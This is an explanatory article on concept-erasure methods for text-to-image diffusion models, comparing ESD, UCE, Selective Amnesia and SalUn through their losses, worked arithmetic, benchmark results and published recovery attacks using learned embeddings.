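# Concept erasure in diffusion models trained on concept images rather than prompts

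## How a diffusion model draws a concept, and what erasing it can mean

Concept erasure techniques change the weights of an image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a particular person, nudity or, in many experiments, something harmless like churches or a species of fish. The generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture guided by a written prompt. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Anyone who runs such a model can switch off a filter on its output, and retraining on cleaned data is slow and still lets some unwanted content through. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the filtered retraining behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. In the paper's test on 4,703 prompts, that model still produced 417 images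 with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

Erasure methods differ in how they specify the concept to remove. Text-keyed erasure defines its loss or weight edit by the concept's prompt and needs no set of concept images. Image-trained erasure computes its forgetting loss on a set of generated or real images. Whether training on pictures of churches removes the concept more thoroughly than training on the word "church" depends on how the generator is built.

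### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion works on compressed representations of images rather than directly on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent $z_0$, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. In version 1.4, the latent holds 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, about a forty-eighth as many as the full colour image. Most erasure methods alter the denoiser, the network between the encoder and decoder.

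To train the denoiser, one mixes a latent with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The step $t$ sets the proportions. At small $t$ the latent is almost clean; at the last step, $T$, almost nothing of the image remains. The denoiser receives $z_t$, the step and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noises and steps:

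$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Predicting the noise also gives an estimate of the clean latent, since one can subtract the predicted noise and rescale: $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. At high noise levels the input contains very little information about the clean latent, so a denoiser that draws a church must rely mostly on what training has stored in its weights.

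Generation starts from pure noise $z_T$ and applies the denoiser repeatedly. The rule that matters most here is DDIM, the sampler of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. In its deterministic form each step takes the current guess at the clean latent and adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level:

$$z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat z_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

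If one entry of the latent is 1.0 at a step where $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, and the denoiser predicts noise of 0.5, the estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.0. If the next step has the proportions 0.8 and 0.6, the entry becomes 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The jump between steps is exaggerated here to keep the arithmetic simple. The steps add no fresh randomness, so with the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed, the starting latent completely determines the image. Song and colleagues found that 20 steps and 1,000 steps from the same starting latent usually gave pictures with the same main features, which suggests that the starting latent works as a code for the image. Such a code can be found by running the steps backwards from a picture, a procedure called DDIM inversion that is used later as a recovery test.

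### Where the word comes in

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Its convolutions combine each position with its neighbours, and its self-attention layers let each position draw on every other position in the latent. Neither kind of layer takes text as input.

Text enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors $\tau(c)$, one for each token, and the cross-attention layer combines them with the current image features $\varphi(z_t)$:

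$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(c),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(c),\quad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each location in the picture supplies a query, and how well that query matches each token's key determines how much of the token's value the location receives. Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply the text embeddings, so changing these two matrices can alter how the word "church" affects the picture without altering what the convolutions or self-attention compute from a given input.

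Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars that the model had generated from different prompts. Self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. The evidence is a pair of heat maps from one part of the network, so it illustrates the difference between the layers but doesn't measure it. The two roles also overlap. Cross-attention takes its queries from the picture, and *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) relies on the close relation between cross-attention maps and the structure of the image. Whatever cross-attention adds also passes into the later self-attention layers.

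### Guidance, and what it leaves out

In practice the sampler does not use the prompted prediction as it stands. Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and extrapolates from the unconditional prediction through the prompted one:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

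Suppose for one entry the unconditional prediction is 0.20 and the prediction with "church" is 0.30. At a guidance scale $w$ of 7.5, the sampler multiplies the difference of 0.10 by 7.5 and adds it to the unconditional prediction, which gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

Suppose an erasure method lowers the prompted prediction to 0.20. The difference between the prompted and unconditional predictions is then zero, so the word "church" has no effect at any guidance scale. But the unconditional prediction is still 0.20, so given a noised picture of a church and an empty prompt, the model does the same thing as the original.

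### Two text-keyed methods

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, pushes the prompted prediction past that point. It starts from a wish to make an image $x$ less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept: $P_\theta(x) \propto P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^\eta$, where $\theta^*$ denotes the frozen original weights and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule and the link between noise predictions and gradients of log probability turn this into a training target:

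$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

With the numbers above and $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the unconditional prediction is unchanged, guidance at 7.5 then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 before. The derivation has a gap, because it starts from the probability of an image regardless of the prompt but ends with a rule only for the prediction under the concept's prompt. The loss does not include the edited model's unconditional prediction.

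ESD needs no collection of images because it generates its own during training. At each of 1,000 updates, the model being trained produces a partly denoised latent from the concept's prompt. The frozen copy makes its two predictions on that latent, and the loss compares the edited model's prompted prediction with the target. At least early in training, many of these latents must be partly formed images of churches.

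The method has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u changes all the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, the style disappeared mainly when the prompt named him. ESD-u also removed aspects of it from other painters' styles. They recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which prompts often produce without naming it. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that erasing nudity requires training outside cross-attention, and speculates that the negatively guided target was the real weakness.

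Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, dispenses with latents altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat $W_K$ and $W_V$ as ordinary linear maps and solve for new ones. For each concept to erase, with text embedding $c_i$, they choose a destination $c_i^*$: for an artist's name, say, the embedding of "art". They also list concepts to preserve, $c_j$, and minimise

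$$\sum_i \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W^{\text{old}} c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_j W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + \sum_j c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute, but it can go wrong when the concept to erase and the concept to keep have similar embeddings. Suppose the old weight is the single number 2 instead of a matrix, and both concepts have the embedding 1. The erased concept should now map to 1, and the kept one should still map to 2. The formula gives a new weight of (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so both concepts map to 1.5 and neither reaches its target. Concepts with well-separated embeddings interfere much less.

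Both papers tested the erasure of ten object classes by generating 500 images per class and counting how many a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, assigned to the right class.

| | Original model | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church, after erasing church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% |
| Tench (a fish), after erasing tench | 78.4% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of the ten erased classes | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
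| Average of the classes not erased | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

In the church row, UCE did far better than ESD-u, even though UCE cannot change the layers that process the picture without text. In some cases ESD-u had removed only the crosses from the churches. But the test prompts name the class, and UCE only redirects that name. The score would be low whether the model could no longer draw a church or the word "church" now led to something else.

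Recent papers still use both methods. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x and UCE among its baselines, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for flow-matching generators, a newer type that predicts a velocity instead of noise. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

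### The hypothesis

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a keyword represents a visual concept poorly. A user can ask for "a banana" or "a yellow fruit that monkeys love", and erasing the first phrase doesn't necessarily erase the second. They therefore train on many varied prompts, which broadens the description of the concept but still relies on words.

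Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) set a more demanding standard in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They consider an image forgotten when the model can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood, and a concept forgotten when the model can no longer generate any image belonging to it, with any prompt or none. They suspect that some existing methods erase a concept only "via a text proxy".

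The hypothesis to test is therefore that text-keyed erasure removes only the link between the word and the picture, while training on concept images removes the ability to draw the concept. If so, the concept should stay erased more reliably in an image-trained model when someone avoids the erased word by supplying a well-chosen starting latent or an image prompt (a picture given to the generator as guidance). This is plausible because the loss acts on noised pictures of churches, which are the inputs the denoiser must be able to complete to draw a church, and because a varied set of pictures covers churches that no short phrase would single out.

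### Three choices inside one loss

The case against is that "trained on images" settles less than it seems to. Many forgetting losses have roughly this form:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_0 \in D_f,\, t,\, \epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \text{target}\|^2$$

$D_f$ is the forget set, the training images that represent the concept to be erased. Most methods add a similar term on a retain set, which contains images of what the model should still be able to draw. Defining such a loss means choosing which images go into it, which prompt $c$ accompanies them, and which weights the optimiser may change. These choices are independent, and papers often report them in different places.

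If every church in the forget set comes with the prompt "a photo of a church", the loss constrains the denoiser only on noised churches under that prompt. Training can reduce this loss by changing how the network responds to the words. Like the ESD loss, it doesn't constrain the unconditional prediction on the same noised churches, even though the training set consists entirely of pictures.

The choice of which weights to train can affect how far an erasure reaches beyond its training prompt. Self-attention and convolutional weights serve every prompt, including the empty one, so changing them under one prompt can spill over to others, as when erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also affects other painters. If training pairs church images with an empty prompt but updates only the cross-attention weights $W_K$ and $W_V$, the edit can act only through the embedding of the empty prompt, and someone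 who supplies a different prompt may get around it.

| | Latents in the loss | Prompt whose prediction or embedding changes | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Generated from the concept's prompt | The concept's | Cross-attention |
| ESD-u | Generated from the concept's prompt | The concept's | Everything except cross-attention |
| UCE | None | The concept's | $W_K$ and $W_V$ only |

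### How the tests keep score

Recovery is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of recovery attempts in which a classifier finds the erased concept in the output. The classifier's errors distort this rate. When Gandikota and colleagues prompted the original, unedited model for cassette players, ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6% of the results, so a recovery rate of 15% on that class could mean complete recovery. Attack success rates should therefore be reported alongside the rate for the unedited model.

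Two other numbers track damage to everything else. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, passes generated and real images through an image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian to each collection of features, and measures how far apart the two are:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the real and generated features, and a lower FID is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, assigns a vector to each, and the score is the similarity between the two vectors; higher is better. Erasure papers commonly compute both metrics on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In the UCE experiments by Gandikota and colleagues, erasing 100 artists raised FID only from 14.49 to 15.09.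 Erasing 500 raised it to 72.40 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.32 to 21.06.

CLIP scores are hard to compare between papers. The ESD paper reports 0.1592 for its unedited model and the UCE paper reports 31.32, a difference that rescaling doesn't explain. FID can also mislead. Erasing nudity with ESD-u improved it from 14.50 to 13.68, which Gandikota and colleagues suggest may be because COCO contains no nudity.

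## Selective Amnesia: retraining the concept's prompt on substitute images

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) erases a concept by training the model to draw something else in response to the concept's prompt. To erase Brad Pitt, for example, Heng and Soh train Stable Diffusion on pictures of ordinary middle-aged men, each paired with the prompt "Brad Pitt". This is image-trained erasure because the forgetting loss uses images, but the images are not meant to show the concept.

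The method comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. Heng and Soh reverse this aim: they start with a model that can generate both A and B and want one that generates only B. They also want to avoid using the original training data, so they use images generated by the model itself.

### Holding the important weights in place

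A network that learns task B after task A usually gets much worse at A. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, address this with elastic weight consolidation. They start from Bayes' rule for the weights $\theta$, given data from both tasks:

$$\log p(\theta|D_A,D_B) = \log p(D_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B. Everything the data from task A can contribute is in the second term, which is intractable for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on $a$, the weights the network had after task A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the second term becomes a penalty on moving away from those weights:

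$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

$F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight $i$, which is the average squared derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight. A large $F_i$ means a small change in the weight strongly affects how well the network fits the old data. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

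If a single weight was 0 after the old task and the new task's loss, $(\theta - 1)^2/2$, is lowest at 1, the total loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2 + \lambda F\theta^2/2$. Its derivative, $\theta - 1 + \lambda F\theta$, is zero at $\theta = 1/(1+\lambda F)$. The weight therefore settles at 0.8 if $\lambda F = 0.25$, but at only 0.2 if $\lambda F = 4$. A large network can then learn the new task mostly by changing weights that mattered little to the old one. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, an equal penalty on every weight left it too little freedom to learn new tasks properly. With the Fisher weighting, it learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones.

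The penalty treats each weight separately, which can be a poor approximation in diffusion models. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that at high noise levels the full Fisher matrix is close to rank one, so a single direction in weight space accounts for nearly all the sensitivity. If there are two weights and that direction is (1, 1), raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has no effect on the fit. The diagonal penalty still penalizes this change, and by the same amount as raising both weights by 1, which does alter the fit.

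### From remembering to forgetting

Heng and Soh rearrange the same rule. Let $D_f$ be the data to forget and $D_r$ the data to keep. The weights they want are the most probable ones given $D_r$ alone:

$$p(\theta|D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta|D_f,D_r)}{p(D_f|\theta)}$$

Selective Amnesia maximises the logarithm of this expression. The numerator describes the model as originally trained, so its logarithm is approximated with the elastic penalty around the original weights $\theta^*$. The denominator becomes $-\log p(x_f|\theta,c_f)$, which favours weights that make the forgotten data less likely. Here $p(x_f|\theta,c_f)$ is the likelihood of the concept's images given the concept's prompt $c_f$. The prompt is therefore part of the derivation before any practical choice about training. ESD instead starts from the probability of an image under any prompt and narrows to one prompt later.

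This objective contains no images of what the model should keep, and in preliminary experiments the model gradually lost the ability to draw those things. Heng and Soh fix this with generative replay. Shin, Lee and colleagues (*Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, 2017) had trained a generator to imitate the data from earlier tasks and mixed its samples with the new data while training a classifier. This preserved almost all of the classifier's accuracy on earlier digit tasks, whereas replaying random noise did not help. An image generator can supply its own replay data, so Heng and Soh have the model generate a retain set before erasure begins and add a term for the likelihood of that set to the objective.

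The other difficulty is the minus sign in front of the concept's likelihood. A diffusion model's likelihood is intractable, so training uses a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For a denoiser, this is essentially the negative of the squared noise-prediction error, summed over steps. Raising the bound raises the minimum possible log-likelihood, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the log-likelihood falls. If a church picture has a log-likelihood of −95 and training pushes the bound from −100 down to −1,000, the log-likelihood may still be −95.

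Heng and Soh tried minimising the bound to make a variational autoencoder forget how to generate the digit 0. A variational autoencoder is an older kind of generator that decodes images from short random codes. The model still generated zeros, and its other digits became much worse despite the replay. The equivalent in a diffusion model is gradient ascent on the denoising error, which has no upper limit.

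### The surrogate objective

Their solution is to raise a likelihood instead of lowering one. They choose a surrogate distribution $q(x|c_f)$, which produces the substitute images, and train the model to generate from it when given the concept's prompt. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_f,\;x\sim q(\cdot|c)}[B_\theta(x,c)] + \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_r,\;x\sim p(\cdot|c)}[B_\theta(x,c)] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

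Here $B_\theta(x,c)$ is the ELBO for image $x$ given prompt $c$, $p_f$ is the distribution of prompts to forget, and $p_r$ is the distribution of prompts to keep. In the second term, $p(\cdot|c)$ is the distribution of images that belong with prompt $c$, approximated in practice by samples from the original model. $F_i$ is now the average squared derivative of the ELBO with respect to weight $i$, also computed on the model's own samples.

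For Stable Diffusion the same objective is easier to read as a loss to minimise. With $D_q$ for the set of substitute images, and leaving out constants and the relative weights of the terms, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_0\in D_q}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(z_0,c_r)\in D_r}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary denoising loss, applied to substitute images captioned with the concept's prompt. Its target is the noise added to the image, so unlike the naive version, it can't grow without limit as training succeeds.

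Heng and Soh support the surrogate with a theorem. Let $\theta^q$ be the weights that best fit the substitute images under the concept's prompt. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)\,p_f(c)}[\log p(x|\theta^q,c)] \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)\,p_f(c)}[\log p(x|\theta^*,c)]$$

In words, the concept's images are on average no more likely under the new weights than under the old ones. In the proof, the difference between the two sides equals the old model's Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ from the true distribution of concept images minus the new model's. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The theorem assumes that the original model reproduces the data distribution exactly, so the old divergence is zero and the difference can't be positive.

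The inequality follows almost entirely from that assumption. If the original model already fits the concept's images perfectly, no other weights can make them more likely on average, so the inequality holds for weights trained on anything. A corollary does depend on the choice of substitute images. If the new model also reproduces the surrogate distribution exactly, the average log-likelihood of the concept's images falls by $D_{KL}(p(x|c_f)\,\|\,q(x|c_f))$. This fall is larger when the substitutes differ more from the concept.

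If a prompt gives a church nine times in ten and a barn once in ten, and the substitute images have the opposite proportions, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76, and the probability of a church under that prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The probability of a church under an empty prompt doesn't enter the calculation. The result describes weights that fit the substitute images alone, whereas actual training balances that fit against the penalty and the replay.

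### Which predictions the loss leaves free

If someone erases churches by substituting barns, the forgetting term trains the model to denoise images of barns given the prompt "church". As with ESD, no term constrains the unconditional prediction on a noised image of a church.

The loss doesn't cover noised churches under the prompt "church" very well either. At high noise levels a barn and a church are nearly indistinguishable, so what the denoiser learns on one should carry over to the other. At low noise levels the latent may already show a spire, which none of the substitute images have. A starting point that leads the model towards a church could therefore produce latents unlike those the forgetting term trained it on.

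The other two terms favour keeping the old behaviour. Suppressing churches under every prompt would incur the elastic penalty wherever it changed important weights, and would not improve the forgetting term more than suppressing them under the concept's prompt alone. Erasure can still spread to other prompts through the shared weights, but the objective doesn't reward it.

### Results on small image datasets

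Heng and Soh first erased the digit 0 from a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, and the airplane class from diffusion models trained on CIFAR10 and STL10, two collections of small photographs with ten classes each. The substitute images were uniform random noise. A separate classifier then classified 500 images that each model generated for the erased class. If no trace of the class remained, the classifier would ideally assign that class a probability of 0.1, and the entropy of its output would reach the maximum of 2.30.

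On the digits, the probability fell from 0.967 to 0.058 and entropy rose from 0.10 to 2.19. On STL10, the probability fell from 0.987 to 0.019, but FID on the other nine classes worsened from 14.5 to 18.0. Heng and Soh attribute the damage to the small replay set of 5,000 images. On CIFAR10 they also varied the penalty and removed the replay:

| CIFAR10, airplane erased | FID on the other nine classes | Probability of "airplane" | Entropy |
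|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.979 | 0.03 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 19.3 | 0.700 | 0.98 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 9.08 | 0.156 | 1.47 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 8.41 | 0.142 | 1.17 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 8.33 | 0.235 | 1.07 |
| $\lambda = 10$, no replay | 126 | 0.737 | 0.89 |

Replay matters most, because without it the model can barely draw the remaining classes. At $\lambda = 10$, FID is slightly better than in the original model but variety is slightly lower, which Heng and Soh read as mild overfitting. They take the falling entropy above $\lambda = 10$ as a sign that some information about airplanes remains.

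The probability of "airplane" in the row for $\lambda = 1$ is 0.700, which is surprisingly high. In the one-weight example, a weaker penalty lets the weight move further, so we would expect more forgetting here. The weakly constrained model may still generate airplanes. The classifier may also be unreliable on noisy images unlike those it was trained on, so it could assign a high probability to "airplane" when there is no airplane in the picture.

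### Celebrities and nudity in Stable Diffusion

Noise would be a poor substitute in Stable Diffusion 1.4, since a user who asked for an erased actor in a park would get static. Heng and Soh replaced Brad Pitt with 1,000 images generated from "a middle aged man", and did the equivalent for Angelina Jolie. They used another 5,000 images, generated from prompts written by GPT-3.5, as both the retain set and the data for the Fisher penalty. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs, although preliminary runs reached similar performance in six hours on two.

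Selective Amnesia tested each model on 1,000 images generated from 50 prompts containing the celebrity's name. It used a celebrity detector to measure the average probability that a detected face belonged to that person. It compared the results with those of ESD-x and with those of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampler away from the concept without changing the model's weights.

| | Score, Pitt | Score, Jolie | No face, Pitt | No face, Jolie |
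|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.606 | 0.738 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.005 | 0.033 | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| ESD-x | 0.020 | 0.034 | 34.7% | 32.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.075 | 0.077 | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Selective Amnesia has the weakest erasure scores of the three methods, but it produces a face more often than the other two, as expected from training on pictures of people. Heng and Soh suspect that Safe Latent Diffusion scores well partly because it distorts faces. The scores are also averages of a skewed distribution, in which most faces score close to zero and a few score very high.

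In a few cases, erasure also affected prompts that didn't name the concept. After Heng and Soh erased Angelina Jolie by training all the denoiser's layers, prompting for her film character Maleficent also stopped producing her likeness. Jennifer Aniston's face changed slightly too, while Oprah Winfrey's and Jackie Chan's barely changed. Training only the cross-attention layers preserved Aniston's face but generalised less well to prompts that didn't name Jolie. These observations come from sample images, with no measured rate, and all the tests still used prompts.

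Nudity was harder to erase. Heng and Soh trained only the layers outside cross-attention, pairing four nudity-related prompts with pictures of clothed people. They then tested the model on the 4,703-prompt benchmark that Gandikota and colleagues had used, in which many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. Total detections of exposed body parts fell from 809 in the original model to 292, compared with 204 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 133 for ESD-u. On 1,000 images from a prompt that explicitly asked for nudity, detections fell from 3,845 to 768, compared with 1,363 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 254 for ESD-u.

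Selective Amnesia removed about 80% of detections when the prompt named the concept and 64% on the broader benchmark. It beat Safe Latent Diffusion only when the prompt named the concept. Heng and Soh attribute many of its failures to prompts that invoke artistic styles or figures associated with nudity. The detector makes mistakes, including false positives on Selective Amnesia's images, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern fits a loss that trains on a short list of words.

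*Selective Amnesia* concludes that the method suits specific concepts better than "global" ones such as nudity. It also notes that the Fisher calculation takes a lot of computation, that someone has to choose the substitute images by hand, and that human judges should supplement the automatic scores. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports that, even with retention terms like Selective Amnesia's, erasing more concepts often degrades generation of the broader category they share.

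### Recovery with a learned word

Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia and six other methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They kept the erased model's weights fixed and used example images to learn a new word embedding that made the model draw the concept. They then used ResNet-50 to classify 500 images per class, generated first with the concept's name and then with the learned embedding.

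| | Unedited model, by name | Selective Amnesia, by name | Selective Amnesia, learned embedding | ESD, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 56.2% | 65.6% | 87.4% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 10.2% | 16.0% | 59.7% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 3.0% | 49.0% | 28.6% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.2% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| Average of ten classes | 77.9% | 10.6% | 40.3% | 60.1% |

On average, the learned embedding recovered less from Selective Amnesia than from ESD, which gives the image-trained method some support. But the results vary widely by class. Selective Amnesia had barely erased churches, and the embedding recovered French horns almost completely. Pham and colleagues trained these object models themselves by adapting Heng and Soh's scripts, so some of the variation may come from their choices. The embedding also recovered the two celebrities, raising Pitt from 0.0% to 66.6% and Jolie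 from 9.6% to 67.7%.

A learned embedding might in principle enable a model to generate a concept that was absent from its training. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained a digit generator without one digit and found that learned embeddings worked much worse for that digit. They conclude that erasure methods, including Selective Amnesia, may be acting as a form of "input filtering", which blocks the words used during erasure but still allows other inputs to produce the concept.

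The learned embedding still enters through cross-attention, so this experiment doesn't test what the model can draw without text. Rusanovsky and colleagues didn't include Selective Amnesia among the nine methods they tested with inverted latents. The closest evidence comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who erased Van Gogh's style in *VisualErase* with a version of their image-based loss applied only under the images' prompts. Although this loss, unlike Heng and Soh's, trains on noised pictures that show the style, a text-free inversion test still recovered the style in 66% of attempts, compared with 76% for the unedited model.

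## SalUn: changing only the weights that respond to the concept's images

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, trains on pictures that show the concept, whereas Selective Amnesia trains the concept's prompt on pictures that don't. To erase churches, *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a forget set of church images to find the denoiser's weights that respond most to churches. It then retrains only those weights, until the denoiser gives the same output for a noised church image whether the prompt is "church" or some other prompt.

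SalUn comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Unlearning methods are judged against a model retrained from scratch without those data. Random labelling, one of the simplest techniques for classifiers, gives each image in the forget set (the data to be removed) a wrong label and fine-tunes the classifier on these labels. When Fan and colleagues tried this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, erasing airplanes also degraded images of other classes. When they fine-tuned only on the retain set (the remaining data), the generator still produced airplanes. SalUn uses random labelling but freezes part of the network to try to limit the damage to other classes.

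### Choosing the weights

The first step computes the ordinary denoising loss on the forget set, with each image under the concept's own prompt $c_f$. The gradient of this loss, $\ell_f$, at the original weights $\theta^*$ gives one number per weight. A mask $m$ then marks every weight whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold $\gamma$, ignoring its sign:

$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\partial \ell_f/\partial\theta_i| \ge \gamma \text{ at } \theta=\theta^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

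Training can change only the marked weights, so the edited model is $\theta = \theta^* + m\odot\Delta\theta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Fan and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to the median gradient size, so about half the weights can change.

Here is one training step for a network with five weights and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight | Original value | Gradient of $\ell_f$ | Mask | Gradient of the training loss | New value |
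|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The median gradient size is 0.07, so training can change only weights 2, 3 and 4. Weights 1 and 5 stay frozen even though the training loss has its largest gradients at those weights. This can happen because the mask comes from the denoising loss, while the training that follows uses a different loss.

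Selective Amnesia also scores each weight, but it penalizes changes to weights that matter for the model's general output, whereas SalUn lets weights change if they matter for the concept. Selective Amnesia would protect a weight that helps to draw both churches and barns, while SalUn would probably retrain it.

The scores also differ in how they average gradients. SalUn averages the gradient over the forget set before taking its absolute value, whereas Fisher information averages the squared gradient. If one church picture gives a weight a gradient of 3 and another gives it −3, the average is 0 and SalUn freezes the weight. The average square is 9, so the weight would count as highly important under Fisher information.

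### Swapping the prompt

The second step fine-tunes the marked weights on this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0\in D_f,\,t,\,\epsilon,\,c'\ne c_f}\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(z_0,c_r)\in D_r}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\|^2$$

The first term compares the denoiser's prediction for a noised church image under the prompt "church" with its prediction for the same latent under another prompt $c'$, such as "garbage truck". The second term is the usual denoising loss on the retain set, weighted by $\beta$.

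In the first term, the paper's formula and pseudocode both keep the concept's image and change the prompt. Fan and colleagues' conference slides also describe pairing each concept image with a "misaligned concept". The paper's prose instead describes pairing the concept's prompt with an image that doesn't show the concept, which would make SalUn much like Selective Amnesia.

Suppose that for one entry of a noised church image, the original model predicts 0.30 under "church", 0.12 under "garbage truck" and 0.20 under an empty prompt. The forgetting term is (0.12 − 0.30)² = 0.0324, and it falls to zero if the "church" prediction drops to 0.12. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler then receives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.12 − 0.20) = −0.40, the same value as for the prompt "garbage truck". The prediction under the empty prompt can stay at 0.20. ESD's target for the same entry was 0.10, so the two methods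 can move the "church" prediction to nearly the same value, although only SalUn needs a set of church images.

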